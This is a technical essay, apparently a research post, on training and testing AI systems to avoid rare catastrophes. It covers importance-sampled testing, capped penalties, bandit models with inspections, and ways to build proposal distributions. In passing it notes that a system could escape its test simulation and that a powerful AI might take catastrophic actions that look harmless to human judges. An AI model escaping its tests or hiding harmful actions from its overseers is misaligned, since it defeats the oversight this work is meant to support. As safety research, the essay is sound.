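| Very fast | 1.0 | 1 in 1,000 | −999 | between −109 and −0.1 |

The best choice is medium speed. In ordinary testing at this speed, the robot would fall once in 10 million runs, with a penalty of a million units. When the cases come from a proposal that satisfies the ratio bound, at least one run in 100 ends in a fall, and the penalty for each fall is no more than 10 units, so the cap of 110 never takes effect.

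At the highest speed the cap can take effect, and a true mean of −999 may appear as −0.1. The learner still makes the right choice, because −0.1 is far below the 0.7 of medium speed. The size of the error depends on the proposal. If only 1% of draws end in a fall, each with the full penalty of 110, the mean penalty is 1.1, and if all of them do, it is 110.

The proof doesn't need a risk-free arm, only one whose mean true payoff is at least zero. Medium speed would meet this condition if the slow setting did not exist. If the best arm had a mean true payoff of −v, with v > 0, raising the cap to (ε+b+v)a would restore the guarantee.

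### How many tests the cap saves

In this example the cap reduces the largest possible penalty from a million to 110, so the range of the payoff falls from 1,000,001 to 111, a factor of about 9,000. The bound on the number of steps grows with the square of the range, so it falls by a factor of about 81 million. *Online Learning 2* gives the change as a factor of a(ε+b)/(b+1/τ), which is about 1/9,000 here. This is roughly the ratio of the two ranges, but it should be squared.

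However, the factor of 81 million compares two pessimistic bounds. A bound that uses only the range must cover arms that fail about half the time, because their payoffs vary the most. An arm worth considering fails around once in a million uses, and its payoffs vary much less. Suppose its mean penalty is 1.1, the highest at which the cap is certain not to take effect. The variance of its raw payoff is about 1.1 million, compared with 250 billion for an arm that fails half the time. Under the ratio bound, the relative variance of the weighted penalty is at most 99, so the variance of its capped payoff is at most about 120.

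Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, takes the variance into account. With ten arms and δ = 5%, it gives the following numbers of tests for each arm, if the learner tests all arms equally often and picks the one with the highest average:

| Payoff | Using only the range | Using the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | about 10¹⁵ | about 4.7 billion |
| Capped | about 13 million | about 520,000 |
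| Reduction | about 81 million times | about 9,000 times |

The factor of 9,000 in *Online Learning 2* is therefore about right for a learner that uses the variance, although the post derives its step bounds from the range alone.

Testing every arm equally often is also better in practice than Median Elimination. Hassidim, Kupfer and Singer (2020), in *An Optimal Elimination Algorithm for Learning a Best Arm*, calculate that it needs fewer samples whenever there are fewer than 2¹⁵⁰⁰ arms. Median Elimination avoids a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of arms, but its constants are huge. Theorists still build on it, and *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification* (2026) uses a version of it as a subroutine. Hassidim and colleagues offer a replacement that needs over 6,000 times fewer samples when there are very many arms. Its sample size still grows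 with 1/ε², so a wide range of payoffs increases the number of samples by the same factor as before.

In a comment on *Online Learning 2*, Christiano said that the step bound was pessimistic. It grows with the square of a, and he suspected that it should grow only in proportion to a. Taylor replied that the square was almost certainly unnecessary and that they had not tried hard to remove it. She suggested using the fact that the best arms have a low estimated risk on average to show that their estimates are rarely far from the mean.

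The variance calculation supports both of them. For an arm that the cap does not affect, the variance of the penalty is at most (a−1)(b+ε)², which grows in proportion to a. *Variance-Dependent Best Arm Identification* (2021) gives an algorithm that can use this. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the number of samples it spends on an arm is roughly proportional to

σ²/Δ² + 1/Δ,

where σ² is the variance of the arm's payoff and Δ is how far its mean falls short of the best. If the payoffs have a range of W, the term 1/Δ becomes W/Δ. For an arm with a variance of 120 and a shortfall of 0.1, the two terms are 12,000 and 1,110, and doubling a roughly doubles both. The bound based on the range would nearly quadruple.

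### Tolerating some risk or none

Christiano also thought that the learner might get a similar result more simply, by repeatedly drawing cases from q̂ᵢ and checking that the arm never fails. For a single policy with yes-or-no failures and a = 100, 299 tests were enough. With ten arms, about 530 tests of each give at least a 95% chance of eliminating every arm that can fail. The learner can then compare the rewards of the remaining arms with about 1,060 ordinary runs of each, for the same ε and δ, which keeps the total far below 520,000.

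Taylor answered that her method is meant to achieve a particular trade-off between catastrophes and reward, while Christiano's is meant to avoid all catastrophes. She agreed that the two coincide when τ is zero. As τ shrinks towards zero, the weighted penalty for any failing case eventually exceeds the cap. Every failure then receives the same penalty, (ε+b)a, regardless of its weight.

For the delivery robot, the two aims lead to different choices. Tests that allow no failures would almost certainly eliminate both the medium and highest speeds, since at least 1% of the draws from each speed's proposal end in a fall. But the highest speed is 10,000 times as dangerous in use as medium speed, and the learner has to weight the falls, not just count them, to tell which speed is tolerable. Without the weights, it would deploy the slow setting and earn 0.3 per run instead of 0.7.

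Whether that is a mistake depends on how a catastrophe is defined. Christiano defines it as an event that must not happen even once, and under that definition the slow setting is the right choice. Taylor et al. (2016) similarly call for guarantees that a system will make no significant mistakes after a certain period, and consider them essential where a small mistake can have catastrophic effects. A company that operates cars or aircraft cannot literally meet this standard, because every useful policy carries some risk. A rule that rejects all such policies cannot be used to choose among them.

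Adversarial training usually aims for no failures. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler describes an attempt to train a language model to write the next sentence of a fan fiction story without introducing any new injury, which stood in for the catastrophic behaviour of a future AI system. Christiano regarded Taylor's method as another example of adversarial training, whereas the post describes it as a form of *red teaming*, in which testers act as attackers, with q̂ᵢ as the red team.

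Taylor's learner chooses among policies that stay the same throughout. In adversarial training, each failure the adversary finds goes into the training data and changes the policy. A policy that has learned to avoid its old failures has a new risk distribution, so for the guarantee to hold, the trainer would need a new guess after every round of training, and a new reason to believe that guess satisfies the ratio bound.

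### When the assumptions fail

*Online Learning 2* acknowledges that its requirements seem "very tricky to meet", starting with a valid guess for every arm. If each of 100 guesses independently had a 99% chance of satisfying the bound, all of them would do so only 37% of the time. A bad guess for a safe arm does no harm, but the learner picks the arm that looks best, so one bad guess can ruin the choice by making a dangerous arm with a high reward look best.

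Suppose the robot's highest speed has a true ratio bound of 10,000, but the learner believes it is 100. If every failing case is underweighted this much, only one draw in 10,000 ends in a fall. The weighted penalty for each fall is 10 million, and the cap reduces it to 110. The mean capped penalty is then about 0.01 instead of 1,000. The highest speed now seems to be worth 0.99, more than the 0.7 of medium speed, so the learner deploys a robot that falls once in a thousand runs.

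The learner can guard against this by discarding any arm as soon as one of its weighted penalties exceeds the cap. If the ratio bound holds, this rule never discards an acceptable arm, because a weighted penalty is at most a times the mean penalty and can exceed (ε+b)a only if the mean is above b + ε. If the bound does not hold, the rule may discard an acceptable arm, but it would also discard the robot's highest speed after about 10,000 draws on average. The rule cannot help if the proposal never samples the failures, because the arm's weighted penalties then never exceed the cap.

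To trade risk against reward, the learner must also know p, not just be able to draw cases from it. If its formula for p makes icy floors ten times too rare, the estimated penalty for falls on ice will be ten times too small, whatever proposal it uses. Tests that allow no failures avoid this problem because they use no weights and only need failures to make up at least 1/a of the draws.

The learner must also observe the risk C(x,i) itself, not only whether a catastrophe happened. If dangerous cases lead to a catastrophe one time in ten, the weighted penalty for each observed catastrophe is ten times as large, and a cap of 110 could cut off most of it. The learner could then estimate an arm's mean penalty as only 0.11 when it is actually 1.1. It would have to raise the cap tenfold to restore the guarantee.

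Someone must also recognise a catastrophe when it occurs in testing. Christiano warned that a powerful AI system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human judge. He thought the judge should be a team of humans and AI systems that together are more competent than the system being trained.

Finally, testing has to be harmless, because the method causes catastrophes on purpose. If failures are yes-or-no and a is 100, 520,000 tests of an arm that can fail will produce at least about 5,200 catastrophes. *Online Learning 2* notes that the procedure would not work if the AI system could escape from its simulation, since failures during testing would then be real. Carey's sequel, *Online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes*, calls the model oversimplified because it separates testing cleanly from deployment and gives the learner a fixed distribution of cases.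 *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) says that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees make the even broader assumption that the learner can recover from any mistake.

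## Checking for catastrophes during deployment

A developer who has no harmless way to test a system must look for catastrophes while the system is in use. Carey's sequel to *Online Learning 2*, which again describes an idea of Taylor's, models this problem. The learner faces T cases in sequence. For each case, it picks an arm, then tosses a biased coin to decide whether to act or to inspect what the arm would do. An inspection reveals the reward and the catastrophic risk, but the learner earns nothing on that step. If it acts, it receives the payoff without observing it.

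The cases need not come from a fixed distribution, so the learner doesn't have to know p. An adversary sets the rewards and risks at each step after seeing how likely the learner is to choose each arm. The learner aims for low *regret*, which is the total payoff of the best single arm on the same sequence minus the learner's own total. It also tries to make few inspections, because inspecting a case prevents a catastrophe but earns nothing.

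### How often to inspect

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the payoff is R − C/τ, as in the test-phase model. Let z be the largest expected penalty that the learner will accept from a single action. The ideal inspection probability is

s = min(C/(zτ), 1),

which is the expected penalty as a fraction of z, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose an overseer can check the delivery robot's plan before it moves, with τ = 10⁻⁶ and z = 10:

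| Catastrophic risk C | Expected penalty C/τ | Ideal inspection probability s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 10% |
| 5 in a million | 5 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 100% |

The learner cannot compute s, because it does not know C until it has inspected. Carey assumes that it has an estimate ŝ that is never below s. For the arms that the learner picks, the estimates must also satisfy

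Σ ŝ ≤ H Σ s

over the whole sequence, where H is a constant. H limits how many inspections the learner wastes on safe cases.

H plays the same part as the ratio bound a. Dividing s and ŝ by their totals turns each into a distribution over the T steps, and

s/Σs ≤ ŝ/Σs ≤ H ŝ/Σŝ.

This is the ratio bound with a = H. If no risk is above zτ, the distribution s/Σs is exactly the risk distribution over the steps. H therefore limits the number of inspections, just as a limits the number of tests.

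But the assumption about ŝ is stronger than a ratio bound. A proposal with a = 100 may give a failure a hundredth of its proper weight, whereas ŝ must equal 1 on every case riskier than zτ. If the robot is certain to fall on an icy floor and ŝ is 0.99, the learner acts 1% of the time, and its expected loss on that one step is 10,000. A learner with a valid proposal could construct a suitable ŝ by multiplying q̂ by a and by Σs, but it would have to know Σs, the total risk in the sequence, in advance. The limit on the total is also hard to meet if the arms the learner picks carry no risk, because Σs is then zero and a single false alarm violates the assumption.

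### The algorithm and its guarantee

The learner uses the capped payoff S = R − min(C/τ, z), which lies between −z and 1. The cap never changes the payoff of an action the learner takes, because the learner always inspects when C/τ is above z.

The actual inspection probability u is the larger of ŝ and a small base rate γ. The base rate ensures that the learner keeps collecting information about cases that look safe. After an inspection it records S/u, and after an action it records zero. The average is

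u · S/u + (1 − u) · 0 = S,

so the record is unbiased. If the learner inspects one time in ten and the payoff is 0.8, it records 8 on that occasion and zero on the other nine. The factor 1/u is an importance weight, and the base rate keeps it from exceeding 1/γ.

An algorithm called Exp3 uses these records to choose among the K arms. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe it in terms of losses between 0 and 1. At each step the learner:

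1. draws an arm from its current probabilities, which start out equal;
2. divides the arm's loss by the probability of drawing that arm, and adds the result to the arm's running total;
3. gives every arm a new probability proportional to exp(−η × total), where η is a learning rate.

Step 2 uses importance sampling again, this time over arms. The learner has to randomise, since an adversary that could predict its choice could make that arm lose every time. Exp3's average regret over T steps with K arms is at most √(2TK ln K), which is about 6,800 for ten arms and a million steps.

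Carey's recorded payoffs have a range of (z+1)/γ instead of 1, which multiplies the regret bound by the same factor. He sets z = T^(1/6) and γ = T^(−1/6), so the bound is of order T^(1/3) × T^(1/2) = T^(5/6).

The bound on the number of inspections relies on the assumption that one arm carries no risk, which means the best arm's total payoff is at least zero. If the learner's regret on capped payoffs is small, its total capped penalty cannot be much more than its total reward, which is at most T. Each capped penalty equals zs, so Σs is at most about T/z = T^(5/6). Inspections due to ŝ therefore total at most about H·T^(5/6), and the base rate adds γT = T^(5/6) more. Carey's proof leaves out the base-rate inspections, but including them changes only the constant. Each inspection also forgoes a reward of up to 1, which adds a term of the same order to the regret.

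The regret and the number of inspections are therefore both of order T^(5/6), with a constant that depends on K, H and the confidence level but not on τ. Since the best arm earns at least zero, the expected number of catastrophes is at most τ times the sum of T and the regret. For a billion cases and τ = 10⁻⁶, this bound still allows a thousand catastrophes or more. Setting τ to 10⁻²⁰ makes even one catastrophe very unlikely without weakening the regret bound. But s rises as τ falls, so ŝ must be exactly 1 on more cases.

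### A gap in the proof

Carey's theorem makes a high-probability claim, but its proof treats Exp3's regret bound as if it held on every run, when it limits only the average regret across runs. The theorem therefore does not follow from the bound Carey cites. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi explain why this matters. The estimated loss of an arm has a variance of about one over the probability of drawing it, and that probability can become tiny. Even if the learner mixes in a small share of uniformly random choices, the variance of an arm's estimated total loss can be of order T^(3/2). Its typical error is then of order T^(3/4), far larger than the √T in the regret bound.

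A variant called Exp3.P fixes this step. It adds a small constant to each arm's estimated gain before dividing by the arm's probability, which makes serious underestimates unlikely, and it sometimes chooses an arm uniformly at random. For gains between 0 and 1, its regret is at most 5.15√(TK ln(K/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. Multiplying this bound by (z+1)/γ again gives T^(5/6). *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (2016) gives Exp3-IX as another algorithm with a high-probability guarantee, and proves that neither guarantee can be improved much.

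The proof also treats the best arm as fixed in advance, but the adversary's later choices can determine which arm is best. Applying the error bound to all K arms at once fixes this and adds only a logarithmic factor.

The repaired theorem has the same exponent but large constants. With ten arms, H = 1 and 95% confidence, it takes about 20 billion cases for its regret bound to become better than that of a learner that inspects everything. Beyond that, cutting the average regret per case to a tenth takes a million times as many cases.

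Carey calls his bound very loose and hopes for one nearer T^(2/3). Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report a result that gives part of this improvement, for learners that can observe only m of T outcomes. A learner that observes each outcome with probability m/T has average regret of order T√(K/m), and no method can achieve a lower order. This result multiplies the usual regret by only √(1/γ), whereas Carey's proof in effect multiplies it by 1/γ. If the learner sets both z and 1/γ to T^(1/5), the average regret and the number of inspections both fall to order T^(4/5), apart from logarithmic factors.

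### Making rare events frequent in a simulator

The hardest part of Carey's model is obtaining ŝ. An older method doesn't need ŝ when the rare events come from the environment and a simulator can produce them on demand. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, consider events such as a gust of wind that overturns a robot. At each state, the system makes a rare transition with probability ε and a normal one with probability 1 − ε, whatever the agent does. The learner is given ε but not the details of either kind of transition. The only simulator setting it can change is the probability of a rare event, which it raises from ε to ε̂.

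The learner estimates the value of each state, the discounted reward that a fixed policy will earn from there. In ordinary *temporal-difference learning*, after every step it moves its estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. Frank and colleagues multiply that target by ε/ε̂ after a rare transition and by (1−ε)/(1−ε̂) after a normal one. For positive rewards, the best ε̂ is the share of the state's value that comes from rare transitions. If a one-in-a-thousand event accounts for a third of the value, it should make up a third of the simulated transitions. The algorithm starts with ε̂ = 1/2 and adjusts ε̂ as its value estimates improve. Frank and colleagues prove that the estimates converge, whether the values are stored in a table or computed as a linear function of features.

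The first test used random systems with ten normal states and one rare state, where ε was 0.001. The rare transition gave a reward of about 10,000 instead of about 1, so the rare event was a windfall, not a catastrophe. Ordinary temporal-difference learning took 2,300 real steps for every step of the new method, enough for a 90% chance of at least one rare event, but it still did worse over 70 runs. The new method did almost as well as one that was given every transition probability and could control them all.

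The second experiment simulated a telecommunications network linking ten North American cities, with each episode covering ten years. Each link failed about once every four years, and undelivered traffic incurred heavy penalties. The new method raised the failure rate until each link failed about every 54 days, and its estimates converged quickly. The ordinary estimates varied widely and converged slowly, but reached the same value in longer runs. The paper gives the daily chance of at least one failure among nine links as 0.00896, although its failure rate per link implies 0.0061. Using the larger figure in the weights would have made failures count for nearly 50% more, but the new method's agreement with the longer ordinary runs suggests that the weights did not use it.

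The method changes only how often rare events occur, so at a given state it doesn't underweight any kind of failure relative to another. A simulator has no similar setting that makes the policy's own mistakes more frequent. To do that, the tester must know which cases provoke them.

### Asking for help or doing nothing

Two recent models rely on how familiar a case looks instead of on guesses about where the failures are. In the first, by Plaut and colleagues, the agent may ask a mentor what to do. The payoff on each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. It never observes a payoff. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's action on one case is nearly as safe on a similar case,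 lowering the payoff there by at most L times the distance between the cases.

Even with this assumption, they prove that an agent that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe when the mentor is perfectly safe. In their construction, the possible cases fall into many small sections, each with its own safe action, and the agent never asks about most sections. A wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over enough steps a catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

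The prospects improve if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary online setting. For some such classes, the cases also must not concentrate too heavily in any small region. The agent then asks at random with a small probability, much like Carey's base rate, and also asks whenever the case is too far from every earlier query that had the action it now proposes. If a case has n numerical features, the regret falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of queries grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With one feature, the number of queries is of order T^(5/6), the same as Carey's inspections. With ten features, it is of order T^(41/42), so halving the share of steps on which the agent asks takes about 4 trillion times as many steps. The total chance of catastrophe goes to zero only if the mentor's does.

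Liaw and Plaut (2026) remove the mentor in *Learning When Not to Learn*. On each case, the agent either abstains and gets zero reward, or follows an existing policy and gets a noisy reward whose mean is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The cases are independent draws from a fixed, unknown distribution. The policy does well on one familiar case, and its mean reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between cases. They prove that if the average distance from the familiar case is infinite, any agent that always follows the policy on the first step can have infinite expected regret. If every case is at distance T from the familiar one, no agent can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero.

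The algorithm abstains on every case farther away than ln T. It divides the region inside that radius into small cells and acts in each one until the results show that acting there is harmful. With n features, expected regret is of order T^((n+1)/(n+2)), up to logarithmic factors, plus T times the probability of a case beyond the radius. The first term is T^(2/3) with one feature and T^(11/12) with ten. The algorithm requires L and the noise level as inputs.

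The guarantee depends on dangerous cases looking unfamiliar. Suppose an icy floor, where the robot loses a million units, lies at a distance of 0.1 from a safe wet one. L must then be at least 10 million, and the regret bound grows in proportion to L, so the bound again depends on the size of the catastrophe, which Carey's cap had prevented. With a million cases, the trusted radius is about 14, so if the wet floor is familiar, the ice lies well inside that radius and the robot will try the ice at least once. As Liaw and Plaut acknowledge, errors in their model are irreparable only for a fixed T, because over a long enough run later rewards can make up for any loss. The mentor model works better for this example. Its payoffs are probabilities, so L need only be about 10, and the distance at which the agent asks for help shrinks as T grows.

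## How the proposal distribution is estimated

How a tester builds a proposal with a small ratio bound depends largely on what information is available. This may be a formula for p, a graded score that measures how close each run came to failing, a few known failures, or records of weaker versions of the system.

### Shifting a known distribution

*Exponential tilting* needs a formula for p and some idea of which direction leads to failure. For a single numerical input, it multiplies p by an exponential:

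q̂(x) = p(x) e^(θx)/Z,

where θ sets the strength of the tilt and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If p is a standard normal distribution, the result is the same bell curve with its centre at θ instead of 0. Replacing a fair coin with one that comes up heads 90% of the time is also a tilt.

Suppose a system fails when a standard normal input, such as the strength of a gust, exceeds 4.75, which happens about once in a million uses. The tester moves the centre of the distribution to 4.75, so about half of the tests end in failure. The weight falls as the gust gets stronger, so among failures it is highest at the threshold. The ratio q/q̂ there is 12.4, so a = 12.4 is valid. The relative variance is 5.4, so a 10% standard error takes about 540 tests. Hesterberg recommends placing the centre on the threshold because, for normal inputs, this minimises the largest weight among the failures.

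Suppose the system also fails when the input is below −4.75. The same proposal produces such an input about once in 10²¹ draws. For any practical number of tests, the estimate settles at half the true value, and the results look as steady as before.

The remedy is to use one tilt for each region of failure. With several independent standard normal inputs, the most likely failure is the failing case b closest to the origin. Moving the centre of the proposal to b gives a case x the weight

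w(x) = exp(−b·x + |b|²/2).

Consider the plane through b that is perpendicular to the line from the origin to b. Every case x on or beyond this plane has b·x ≥ |b|², so its weight is at most exp(−|b|²/2). If all failing cases lie on or beyond the plane, b is a *dominating point*, and a = exp(−|b|²/2)/μ is valid. This value is small if the failures fill a fair part of the space beyond the plane, and large if they fill only a thin sliver of it.

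If some failures lie on the near side of the plane, the tester takes the most likely of them as a second point, and repeats this until every failure lies on the far side of at least one plane. The proposal is then a mixture of the shifted distributions. Giving each point b a share proportional to exp(−|b|²/2) equalises the limits on the weights. For the two-sided gust, an equal mixture of tilts to 4.75 and −4.75 brings a back to 12.4. The bound no longer holds if the tester overlooks a point.

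Hesterberg used this kind of mixture to estimate the risk that an electricity company would run out of oil during a three-month winter, a probability of about 0.003. Bad conditions in any month or combination of months could cause a shortage. A single tilt towards bad conditions in all three months can give unbounded weights to some shortages, and he warns that the observed weights may not show this, because the sample may contain no shortages of that kind. His better design had seven tilts, one for each combination of months, each centred on the border of the shortage region. The tilt for December and January together received 47% of the tilted draws, and the tilt for February alone received 0.1%. With half of all draws coming from p, this design was 55 times as efficient as plain sampling for estimating the shortage probability, compared with 12 times for a single tilt also mixed half and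 half with p.

A tilt can also be based on a score instead of an input. In *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) start from a diffusion model, a neural network that generates test scenarios by gradually removing noise from random numbers. They multiply its distribution by exp(βS(x)), where S estimates how close a scenario is to failure. Among all distributions with the same mean score, the result is the closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The tilt makes failures more common only if they tend to score higher than other scenarios.

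DIFFTILT is a method for finding failures. A tester who used it to estimate their probability would also need all failures to have similar scores. The ratio q/q̂ is proportional to exp(−βS(x)) among failures, so the bound a depends on the failure with the lowest score. If β is 2 and one kind of failure scores five points below the others, its ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times theirs.

### Finding the shift by repeated sampling

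The *cross-entropy method*, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the late 1990s, is useful when the tester has a graded score but does not know where the failures are. The tester chooses a family of distributions q̂_θ and looks for the member with the smallest divergence KL(q‖q̂_θ). Since q does not depend on θ, this is the member that maximises Σ q(x) ln q̂_θ(x). Weighted draws from the current proposal give an estimate of that sum, which leads to the update

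new θ = the value that maximises Σ f(xᵢ) w(xᵢ) ln q̂_θ(xᵢ),

with the sum running over the draws xᵢ. If the family consists of normal distributions with a fixed spread and centre θ, the new centre is the weighted average of the failing draws:

new θ = Σ f(xᵢ) w(xᵢ) xᵢ / Σ f(xᵢ) w(xᵢ).

Draws from p contain almost no failures, so the method begins with an easier target. It treats the 10% of draws with the highest scores as if they were failures, updates θ and draws again. The threshold for the top 10% rises from round to round until it reaches the real one. With large samples, the one-sided gust example goes like this:

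| Round | Centre before | Threshold used | Centre after | Failures under the new proposal | Smallest valid a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.76 | 0.14% | 1,100 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 3.04 | 3.32 | 7.5% | 35 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 4.80 | 52% | 12.4 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 4.75 | 4.95 | 58% | 12.6 |

The last round lowers the divergence but slightly raises a, because the method minimises an average over the failures, whereas a depends on the worst-covered one. The difference is trivial here, but it can be large if the failures have several causes. If a kind of failure that makes up 1% of the risk receives a millionth of its proper share, this adds only about 0.14 to the divergence but makes a at least a million.

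The family of distributions also has to be able to cover the regions where failures occur. If gusts from either direction can cause a failure, the weighted average of the failing draws is close to zero, and a single normal distribution stays where it started or shifts toward whichever side happened to produce the draws with larger weights.

The rising threshold requires a graded score, because if each run only passes or fails, all the passing runs tie and there is no top 10% to select. Uesato and colleagues give this as their reason for not using the method on their humanoid. The finished agent fell too rarely to provide enough failures to fit the proposal distribution.

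### Fitting a density to failures

Testers who have already found some failures can fit a more flexible distribution to them. A *kernel density estimate* places a small bump of probability on each failure, sized by its weight, and adds up the bumps. *Computationally Efficient Nonparametric Importance Sampling* (Neddermeyer, 2008) describes a similar two-step procedure. The tester uses part of the sampling budget for pilot draws from a broad trial distribution q₀, weights each by p(x)f(x)/q₀(x), and fits a density to the weighted draws. The tester then uses the rest of the budget for new draws from that density. Neddermeyer uses a smoothed histogram because it is faster to sample from and evaluate than a kernel density estimate. The advantage of a flexible fit shrinks as the number of input variables grows.

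Because the second set of draws is fresh, the estimate is unbiased for any fitted density that is positive on every failing case. But the pilot draws may miss some of those cases. If a tester of the delivery robot finds ten falls by plain sampling, there is an 11% chance that none of them happened on a flooded floor. A histogram fitted to those ten falls would then give flooded floors zero probability.

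Bumps shaped like a normal distribution never reach zero, but their tails can fall off too fast. If p is normal and the bumps are narrower than p, the ratio q/q̂ grows without limit as the failures become more extreme. Neddermeyer notes that the tails of a proposal should not fall off faster than those of p(x)f(x).

A *normalizing flow* is a neural network that turns draws from a simple distribution into draws from a complicated one by a series of reversible steps. Since every step can be undone, the tester can compute the probability density of any case, and therefore its weight. A recent example is FAMIS, which Helal and Elvira (2026) present in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*. It needs a formula for p and a score S(x) that is zero or below for failures, but it can begin without any known failures. It passes a mixture of normal distributions through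 one shared flow and trains the whole in rounds:

1. It draws cases from the current mixture, but takes a share of them from a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, to look for failures elsewhere. This share starts at 30–50% and falls to 5–15%.
2. It runs the system on each case and converts the score into a soft failure value, 1/(1 + exp(κ(S(x) − u))), which lies between 0 and 1.
3. It gives more weight to the normal distributions that account for most of the soft failures, and adjusts the flow and the normal distributions to fit p multiplied by the soft value. An extra term in the training objective pushes the normal distributions apart, so that they do not all settle on the same failures.

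At first u is about 5, so many safe cases count as partial failures. As training goes on, u falls to zero and κ rises, which turns the soft value into a yes or no. The final estimate uses fresh draws from the trained mixture.

The hardest test used inputs with a funnel-shaped distribution. With 101 inputs, the true failure probability was 6.85 × 10⁻⁶. FAMIS gave a mean estimate of 6.74 × 10⁻⁶, and its estimates varied by 3% when repeated. It used 72,000 runs of the system, while plain sampling would need about 155 million for the same precision.

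The training does not guarantee a bound on the ratio. The final draws do not use the Cauchy distribution, so it cannot protect the estimate from failures that the mixture has missed. In another test, the system failed when the product of two normal inputs had an absolute value of at least 10, which gives four separate failure regions. The typical error was 2% of the true value with four normal distributions in the mixture and 49% with two. Running ten times as many cases in each round reduced the 49% only to 38%. Helal and Elvira note that the number of distributions is easy to choose when the tester knows how many regions there are.

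Low variation between runs does not show that a flow has found all the failures. On the funnel problem with 51 inputs, an earlier flow method called REIN gave a mean estimate of 3.03 × 10⁻⁶, with a variation of 3%, when the truth was 1.37 × 10⁻⁵. (The average logarithmic error that the paper prints for REIN, 6.05, does not fit these figures, which imply about 1.5.)

### Learning from weaker versions

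Uesato and colleagues tested a humanoid agent for which they had neither a graded score nor enough failures to learn from. But the agent had fallen much more often earlier in its training, so they trained a neural network on the records from that period. The network predicted the chance of a fall from the starting pose, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. They used the last 200,000 episodes and left out the beginning of training, when falls were very common.

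Let f̂(x) be the predicted chance that the finished agent fails on case x. The tester draws a case from p, keeps it with probability √f̂(x), and otherwise discards it and draws another. Only the cases that survive go to the simulator. Their distribution is

q̂(x) = p(x) √f̂(x)/Z,

so the weight is Z/√f̂(x), where Z is the average of √f̂ over many draws from p. Predictions are cheap compared with running the system, so the tester can afford a large sample for Z. The weight does not contain p, so the tester needs only a way to draw cases from it, not a formula.

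A predictor trained on weaker agents will usually overestimate how often the finished agent fails. This does no harm if the overestimate is by the same factor everywhere, because that factor appears in both Z and √f̂(x) and cancels. The predictor has to learn which poses are harder than others, and it can learn this from any version of the agent that has trouble with the same poses. The ratio bound no longer holds if the finished agent fails in a way the earlier ones did not. As a precaution, the humanoid's predictor compared each pose with the 32 most similar ones in its records and gave unfamiliar poses higher failure probabilities.

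The researchers first used the predictor only to find a failure. They drew 10,000 poses at a time and ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted chance of a fall. For the median agent, finding a fall took 33 episodes on average. In a second experiment, an agent drove a simulated car around randomly generated tracks, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. Finding a collision took about 5 episodes instead of 1,000.

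A simpler alternative was to rerun the poses that had caused falls during training. This took about 10,000 episodes for the median humanoid, but one of the five agents had learned to handle all its old failures, though it could still fall from new poses.

The predictor saved less when the aim was to estimate the failure probability:

| Task | Episodes with the predictor | Episodes with plain sampling |
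|---|---|---|
| Find one humanoid fall (median agent) | 33 | 110,000 |
| Estimate the humanoid's risk to within a factor of 3, with 95% confidence | 15,000 | 510,000 |
| Find one driving collision (median agent) | 5 | 1,000 |
| Estimate the driving risk to within a factor of 3, with 95% confidence | 750 | 11,000 |

An estimate has to cover all failures, whereas a search can concentrate on the single worst pose. Uesato and colleagues take the accuracy of their estimates as a sign of good coverage, since a neglected kind of failure would have enormous importance weights. But this test is lenient, because an estimate that missed half the risk would still be within a factor of 3 of the truth.

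Using the estimates to help choose among the 50 versions of the humanoid led to a version more than three times as reliable as the one expected from plain sampling.

### Why the square root

The square root in this proposal comes from the randomness of the outcome. Let f(x) be the true chance of failure on case x. A test then contributes w(x) with probability f(x) and zero otherwise, so its mean square is

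Σ q̂(x) f(x) w(x)² = Σ p(x)² f(x)/q̂(x).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at least (Σ p(x)√f(x))², with equality when q̂ is proportional to p√f. If the case determines the outcome, f is always 0 or 1, so √f = f and the best q̂ is again the risk distribution q.

Suppose that 10% of the delivery robot's runs are on wet floors, where it falls once in 10,000 runs, and 1 in 100,000 runs are on icy floors, where it always falls. It never falls on any other floor, so wet and icy floors each account for half of the risk.

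| Proposal proportional to | Tests on wet floors | Tests on icy floors | Relative variance | Smallest valid a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 10% | 0.001% | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| pf | 50% | 50% | 5,000 | 1 |
| p√f | 99% | 1% | 2,550 | 50 |

When outcomes are random, the proposal with the smallest a is not always the best. Every test on ice returns the same number, so a few tests are enough to measure that half of the risk. Tests on a wet floor almost always return zero, so the tester needs many of them to measure how often the result isn't zero. Taking the square root moves tests from ice to wet floors, which halves the total number needed even though it raises a from 1 to 50.

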